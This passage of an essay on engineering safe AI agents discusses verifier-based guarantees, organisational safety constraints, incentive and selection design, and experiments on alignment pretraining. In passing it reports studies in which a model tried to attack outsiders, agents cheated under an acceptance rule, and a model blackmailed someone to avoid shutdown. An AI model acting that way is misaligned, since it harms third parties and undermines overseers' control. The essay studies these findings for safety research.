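A barrier protects one quantity, but *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending such guarantees to far more capable systems. The approach combines a world model that describes mathematically how an AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows that the outputs meet the specification according to the world model. The AI can remain a black box. In the trading example, the world model is the sum that gives the next exposure, the specification is the limit of 100, and the verifier is the program that checks each order.

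Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide.

| Component | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model of causes and effects that experts have fully audited |
| Safety specification | A rule in ordinary language that another AI interprets | A formal rule whose every part people have audited |
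| Verifier | Improvised tests | A proof, or a sound upper limit on the probability of failure |

The guarantee can allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps will be safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Long guarantees therefore require an extremely accurate model. They also require knowing ε, which is hardest to estimate in new situations.

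Andrew Dickson objected that nobody can build the world model for the threats that matter most. Engineers verified software for a Mars lander, but their proof covered only errors in the program, not the landing itself. To prove that a DNA synthesiser can never make anything harmful, they would need to model what a new virus does to a human body. In 2022 an advanced simulation covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with such a proof, a buyer would have to check whether the machine they received matched the one in the proof.

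Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They argued that an AI could be seriously dangerous only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This is not convincing, because an AI needs a model good enough for the plan it chooses, whereas a verifier needs one that is right about every plan the AI might propose. They also replied that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, but some methods assume much less than others. A read-only account depends on the database's permission system, while a proof that no email will harm a customer depends on a model of the customers.

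Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, gave a better answer in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). A model can be imprecise as long as it doesn't underestimate the danger. For example, knowing that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be enough to guarantee that a machine won't overheat, even if the exact temperature is unknown. To rule out a virus that infects people, Ammann suggests checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, which doesn't require simulating a body. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies, and it would pass a virus that kills wheat, so passing it doesn't prove that a virus is harmless.

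Steve Omohundro, another co-author, suggested in the discussion below Ammann's post that a synthesiser should make only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. This is much easier to verify because it can be done without proving which sequences are harmful. The board decides which ones are, so the guarantee depends on its judgement.

Ammann accepts that the approach suits electricity grids and supply chains better than chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whose talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* had criticised the proposal, complained that its advocates point to closed, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility and to advanced AI in general when they discuss importance. That criticism is fair. Hatfield-Dodds also said that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee, but the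 guarantee holds only while the world model is right, and a monitor can detect when it isn't and hand control to a backup.

Later developments have mostly helped the verifier. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme based on these ideas. According to its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, the original aim was to show that frontier AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifiable "gatekeeper". ARIA (2025) explained in November that it had dropped a planned phase of machine-learning research because it expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive soon without its help. It has since put more effort into mathematical tools, and its *Safeguarded AI* page names cybersecurity and microelectronics as likely first applications. Engineers designed much of what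 needs modelling in both fields and can describe it exactly, so the choice is consistent with Dickson's objection.

World models for open settings remain much less developed. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models that software can analyse formally, and that they correct these models as they go, but this is a research programme rather than a finished method. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review, warns that predictive accuracy alone does not show that a world model is safe. One reason is that an agent searches for plans that the model predicts will turn out well. If the model is wrong about one plan in a thousand and predicts an excellent result for it, the agent is likely to choose that plan.

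### Limits on an organisation

The people around an agent can weaken its limits as well. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed STAMP, which treats safety as enforcing constraints throughout an organisation. Analysts start with the losses to avoid and work out which constraints would prevent them. They then identify who or what enforces each constraint, including managers, regulators and software, and what information each enforcer receives. An accident can happen even if every part works as designed, because people adapt to pressure and to past success. The X-15's ground controllers, for instance, kept telling the pilot that the flight looked good.

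One constraint on the repair agent might be that an engineer must read each patch to the billing program before it goes live. After six months without a failure, engineers may approve patches in ten seconds each. A manager may give the agent permission to delete records for one urgent job and forget to withdraw it. The limits around the agent can disappear in these ways without any change to the agent itself. Under Leveson's approach, the company would control these changes too. It could make special permissions expire after a day, record how long reviews take, and add a few faulty patches to the queue to see whether reviewers catch them.

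Jeffrey Snover's essay *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, written after a STAMP workshop at MIT, goes further and claims that only systems can be safe or unsafe, never components such as an AI model. Snover gives the example of an application that can answer only "hot dog" or "not hot dog", which is safe no matter how capable its model is. The same model might be unsafe if it gave diagnoses in an emergency room without a doctor.

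The example is good, but the conclusion is too strong. When Järviniemi and colleagues tested different models in the same simulated surroundings, Mythos 5 often tried to attack outsiders and Opus 5.5 never did. Only the model changed, so the difference came from that component (or from how readily it recognised the test). An owner has good reason to ask about both the component and the system around it.

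### What the limits cost

External limits are a strong answer to the critique's point about self-alteration. Tests of an agent go out of date when it changes, but the program that checks its orders doesn't change, so engineers can specify, design, test and copy that program in the classical way. The 2006 chapter by Minai, Braha and Bar-Yam accepts such methods for simple components of complex systems. Limits help much less with open-ended surroundings, because someone still has to name the quantity to protect and every channel that affects it. They also don't guarantee good work, since the trading agent can lose all 60 without its exposure coming near 100.

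Every limit also rules out some useful actions. When a bargain would justify using all 40 of the remaining room, the trading agent can use only a quarter of it if the bargain lasts one step, and 68% if it lasts four. Decision modules have the same problem. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that checks that look only one step ahead need little computation but become too restrictive if the region they rely on is drawn too tightly. The hot-dog application is an extreme case because its limits make it safe but leave it almost no other use.

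A well-chosen limit can restrict the agent's useful work much less. The company can let the repair agent delete records, rather than forbid it, and have the storage system keep copies for 30 days where neither the agent nor its patches can reach them. The agent can then do every job that requires deletion, and the company has 30 days to notice a mistake. An email can't be undone in a similar way once a customer has read it, so the company has to either hold messages for review, which slows the agent down, or accept that some harmful ones will be sent.

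## Engineering by setting incentives, training and selection

Permission settings can stop a company's repair agent from deleting records, but they can't make it write considerate emails. To get good conduct, the critics of classical engineering propose shaping the rewards, training and competition that agents face, and leaving the agents to work out the details.

### Working with adaptation

Krakauer calls this approach emergent engineering and gives it five aims:

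1. Change the rewards or the selection that agents face, so that they have better incentives.
2. Accept that components often err, and find ways to average out their errors.
3. Design for a spread of outcomes instead of a single optimal one.
4. Learn to control nonlinear dynamics, and to predict and influence tipping points.
5. Let the system keep adapting instead of forcing it into one state.

Krakauer thinks people have already done this successfully with vaccines, auctions and neural prosthetics. A vaccine relies on the patient's immune system to produce most of the protection. The seller at an auction doesn't need to know what the goods are worth, because the buyers set the price by competing. A neural prosthetic is an electrical implant that makes up for a lost function such as movement, and it works largely because the brain learns to use it.

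In each case, the adapting system already tended to do what the designer wanted. Immune systems attack pathogens, brains learn to use new signals, and bidders want a good deal. An AI agent's tendencies come from its training, so its designers have to create the helpful tendency before they can use it.

Emergent engineering also keeps parts of the classical process. Vaccine makers specify what a dose must do, test it in trials and then manufacture identical doses. Immune systems differ, so the trials measure how often the vaccine protects people, and engineers already use frequencies of this kind. Krakauer lists nonlinear control theory among the fields that contribute to emergent engineering. The self-tuning autopilot fits the fifth aim well, and it has a stability proof.

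### A guarantee about selfish bidders

Auctions are the best example of what designers can prove about agents they don't control. Suppose three firms want the same hour of computing, which is worth £10 to the first, £8 to the second and £5 to the third. Each submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If every firm bids what the hour is worth to it, the first firm wins, pays £8 and gains £2.

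No firm can do better than by bidding exactly what the hour is worth to it. Call that value v, and let m be the highest bid among the other firms. A winning firm pays m whatever it bid, so its bid affects only whether it wins. Winning brings a gain of v − m, which is positive if m is below v and negative if m is above it. A bid of v therefore wins when winning brings a gain and loses when winning would bring a loss. If the second firm bid £11, for example, it would win and pay £10 for an hour worth £8 to it.

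The performance guarantee is that the hour goes to the firm that values it most. The seller doesn't have to know the firms' values or predict how they will learn from one another. This is also an unusually strong optimality result that meets the engineers' strictest criterion, because truthful bidding is optimal under every model of what the other bidders will do.

The guarantee assumes that each firm knows its own value, cares only about its own gain and acts alone. If the top two firms collude, the second can stay out and the price falls to £5. The first firm then gains £5 instead of £2, and can pay its partner out of the extra £3, which the seller loses. The payment rule also discourages the second firm from breaking the deal, because the first firm's bid is still £10 and the second would have to pay that much to win. If winners paid their own bids, the first firm would have to bid just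 over £5 to profit from the deal, and its partner could then win by bidding slightly more.

The seller can limit the damage by refusing to sell for less than £7, but then the hour goes unused if nobody values it above £6. Collusion is even easier if one company owns both bidding agents, because it can tell one of them not to bid.

Incentives also work only if the agent has a goal they can appeal to. Firms try to make money, but there is little evidence that today's models pursue any single objective of their own. Designers can reward an agent during training, or reward the companies that build and use it, but either way they may reward the wrong thing. In Vaid's experiments, for example, the rule for accepting work led many agents to cheat.

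### Competition between designs

Yaneer Bar-Yam, a co-editor of *Complex Engineered Systems*, relies more on selection. In *Making Things Work* (2004), he proposes evolutionary engineering, in which separate teams design competing versions of a component and users try them in real work. A new version starts in one place while the old one continues everywhere else. If the new version does well, others adopt it, and the old one stays available even after no one needs it. In *When systems engineering fails* (2003), he would keep conventional methods for projects that are not too complex.

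The main evidence is the Advanced Automation System, a failed attempt by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to modernise air traffic control. In *Making Things Work*, Bar-Yam writes that the project cost $3–6 billion between 1982 and 1994 and changed nothing. Bar-Yam accepts that many explanations for the failure are partly right, but says the underlying cause was complexity. A full specification of such a system would be too long for anyone to write or read.

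The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Advance Automation System* (1998) gives a less dramatic account. The FAA spent about $2.6 billion and lost about $1.5 billion of it. One of the system's five parts went into service, and another survived in a reduced form. The auditors blamed overambitious plans, poor oversight and indecision about requirements. One requirement allowed key systems only about three seconds of failure a year. Trying to meet it made the software so complicated that programmers had to rewrite every line once, on average.

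The indecision fits Bar-Yam's theory, since people who can't specify a system will keep changing their minds. But the project was not a fair test of the classical process, because the FAA didn't follow it. GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (1999), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the agency, hoping to save time, had combined phases that federal guidance kept separate. Hilburn, Squires and colleagues use the case in *Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) Advanced Automation System (AAS)* to teach what can go wrong without systems engineering. When the FAA restructured the project, it chose simpler systems and relaxed the three-second requirement to five minutes. Bar-Yam recommends simpler objectives, but an ordinary engineer would too.

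Bar-Yam's plan for trying out new equipment safely is better than the evidence for the theory. Trainee air traffic controllers already direct real aircraft while a supervisor beside them can override their decisions. Bar-Yam would introduce new equipment the same way, by placing an old station that can override the new one beside it. This closely resembles the Simplex architecture.

Selection is also subject to the limits of testing. Bar-Yam argues that a complex system has to work in too many conditions for anyone to test it adequately, but a trial in real work is also a test. Suppose one version of the repair agent breaks something in one job in 1,000 and another breaks something in two jobs in 1,000. If each does 300 jobs, there is a 41% chance that neither breaks anything. The company may then choose the faster version, which could be the more dangerous one. Bar-Yam does warn that a version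 can spread before it has encountered rare but important conditions, and admits that there are no simple guidelines for how fast to adopt one.

Supporters also disagree about how much planning to give up. Bar-Yam (2005), in *About engineering complex systems*, says designers of many highly complex systems should abandon extensive planning. Norman, in *Engineering a Complex System*, applies similar ideas to the centres that direct US air operations, but treats them as an addition to traditional systems engineering, not a replacement.

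### How much to leave unspecified

Buchli and Santini (2005), in *Complexity Engineering*, describe the choice as a trade-off between self-organisation and specification. If N variables describe a system, the engineer constrains some number N_c of them and leaves the other N_u to the system's own dynamics, so that

N_c + N_u = N

A system cannot organise itself if the engineer constrains every variable, and nobody can say what it will do if the engineer constrains none. Classical engineering is the limiting case in which the number of constrained variables, N_c, approaches the total, N. On this view, classical engineering and the engineering of complex systems differ in degree, which is more plausible than Krakauer's contrast between opposing axioms. Ganesh (2020), in *Rebooting Neuromorphic Design*, likewise thinks each suits different situations, and sees the engineer of a complex system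 as a facilitator.

The trade-off is a useful rule of thumb, but counting constrained variables is a poor way to measure it. In one of Buchli and Santini's examples, a single voltage in a computer chip effectively constrains an enormous number of charged particles. By contrast, the trading agent in the previous section has a limit on its total exposure but is free to follow any strategy that stays below it. An owner should therefore ask which variables to constrain before asking how many. Buchli and Santini agree that safety requires limits on some variables, and they note that self-organisation also produces power cuts and panics.

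### Conduct that is almost always acceptable

Minai applies a similar idea to the agent itself. Minai argues that complete control of an artificial general intelligence is impossible, so people should aim for bounded alignment, meaning that the agent's behaviour is "almost always acceptable" to almost everyone who deals with it or is affected by it. Minai bases the phrase on bounded rationality, Herbert Simon's term for the limited reasoning behind satisficing.

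Bounded alignment becomes an engineering criterion once someone replaces each "almost" with a number. Suppose 99.9% of an agent's jobs must be acceptable. That standard would allow a repair agent that does 20 jobs a day about one unacceptable job every 50 days, which many companies would tolerate in an employee. It would also allow a million copies of that agent 20,000 unacceptable jobs a day. Minai expects millions or even billions of agents, so the standard has to become stricter as their number grows.

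Because of the other "almost", an agent that treats 99% of customers well and always cheats the other 1% could satisfy the definition, although no decent employer would accept it. The definition also doesn't distinguish a rude email from a deleted database.

Minai thinks the trade-off between safety attributes, such as obedience, and performance attributes, such as creativity, makes perfect alignment unattainable. But an agent that can deceive won't necessarily do so. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, probably could have cheated in Vaid's experiments but never did. Some safety attributes also improve performance. An agent that reports its failures honestly is more useful than one that hides them. Minai's argument is more convincing for obedience, because an agent that waits for approval of every step can't do much by itself.

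### Teaching values early

Developers usually pretrain a language model on vast amounts of text and then use post-training to teach it how to behave. Minai compares this to civilising an adult who was raised by wolves. Minai would instead teach values from the beginning and in stages, as parents do, so that the agent eventually finds violating them intolerable. Owners similarly house-train a dog before its behaviour becomes too complex.

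In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested part of this idea by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For one model, about 1% of the training text was invented documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well. They then gave the models thousands of imagined dilemmas with two options each. On dilemmas like those in the documents, the model trained without the documents chose the bad option 45% of the time, and the model trained with them did so 9% of the time. On dilemmas from other sources, the figures were 40% and 6%.

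Much of the difference survived post-training. When Tice and colleagues also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose badly 34% of the time and the model trained on the extra documents did so 9% of the time. The extra documents lowered scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points, so the trade-off that Minai describes was small here. However, choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well through a long task, and these models were far weaker than the best ones.

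The results give less support to starting early. After post-training without that instruction, a model that had read the documents throughout training chose badly 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for a model that had read a tenth as many, all in the last 1% of training. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared different times to start removing or rephrasing harmful text. Starting after 20% or 60% of pretraining often produced a more robust model than starting immediately, although the earliest start worked best when the model also used a safety method while generating answers. Neither experiment matched the lessons to the model's growing abilities, so Minai's full proposal remains untested.

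Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical later training can adopt different values, depending on which documents they were trained on earlier. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) shows how fragile this influence can be. The researchers trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about a charter of fair-trading rules, then on 8,192 examples of choosing a ship for a trade route. In every example, the charter and the pursuit of profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. After the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

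The early documents therefore seem to determine how a model interprets ambiguous examples later in training, but a few clear examples can override them. The documents were a weak substitute for demonstrations. The model followed two charter rules that never came up in the later examples 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model trained without the charter. This result is discouraging because Minai needs values to hold in situations that nobody foresaw.

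Other experiments suggest that early values last better when later training doesn't conflict with them. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents about Anthropic's written principles for its models and stories about admirable AIs. In a test where the model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, this training reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but that training itself rewarded harmless behaviour. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) first taught a small model compassion for animals. Its score on a test of this compassion fell from 60.2% to 35.7% after training in general helpfulness, but was 65.2% after training in programming.

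The effects of early training can fade even when later training doesn't obviously conflict with it. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes training a larger model on Tice and colleagues' documents, then on mathematics, programming and reasoning. The documents still improved the model's answers to similar dilemmas, but made no clear difference when it worked as an agent. OpenAI left out the usual safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so the trial doesn't show how the two would work together.

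Minai has in mind the hardest case, an agent that never stops learning. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes simulated learners that picked up good conduct from people and then moved to a setting that rewarded only finished tasks. Without reminders, their chance of breaking the rules rose above 99% within five exposures to each situation. Learners that kept training on their earlier experience mostly retained what they had learned. If real agents behave similarly, somebody will have to keep teaching them values after the early lessons.

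### Licences, supervision and liability

Minai would expect no better conduct from AI agents than from well-behaved people and trained animals. But people's good conduct depends on outside checks as well as upbringing. Drivers need licences, trainees work under supervision, and anyone who causes harm may be held liable. Minai doubts that human testing and control can keep future agents in line. If those doubts are right, agents would lack some of the checks that make people's conduct good enough to serve as the standard.

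Licences work for people partly because character changes slowly. A driver who passes a test in March will probably drive much the same way in April. Agents are easier to test in one respect, since a test of one copy applies to every identical copy, whereas each human driver needs a separate test. But agents lose this advantage when they are altered. After the 164 examples, Baines and colleagues' model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as readily as before, so an examiner who only interviewed it would not have noticed the change. An agent's licence would therefore have to lapse whenever the agent changed, like the guarantee for one monthly version of the repair agent.

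Unlike an employer supervising a person, the owner of an agent can use a saved copy to read its memory and rerun its past work under slightly different conditions. But a supervisor can't watch a thousand agents that each work faster than a person the way she could watch one trainee controller. She would have to check a sample of their work or use software that she has reason to trust.

Fines and prison deter people because people have something to lose, but an agent has no money of its own, and deleting one copy leaves the others running. Agents are more like dogs than employees in this respect. The law generally holds a dog's owner responsible, which gives the owner a reason to use a lead. Companies that build or use agents can bear liability in the same way, as long as they have enough money or insurance to pay for the damage.

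Insuring agents is harder when they are copies of one another. If each of 10,000 drivers independently has a 1% chance of an accident in a year, an insurer can expect about 100 accidents and will almost always see between 70 and 130. If 10,000 copies of an agent instead share a fault that has a 1% chance of appearing each year and makes them all fail, the average is still 100 failures a year, but all 10,000 would fail in about one year per century and none would fail in the other years. Krakauer's advice to average out the errors of components therefore works for the independent drivers but not for the copies. Using agents from several developers would help, provided that their faults differ.

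Altering an agent also makes it harder to decide who should pay for the damage it causes. If the repair agent destroys a customer's data, the cause may be the developer's training, the company's notes or something the agent learned on the job. Unlike with a dog, an investigator who has saved copies of the agent can run it again with and without the notes and compare how often it destroys the data.
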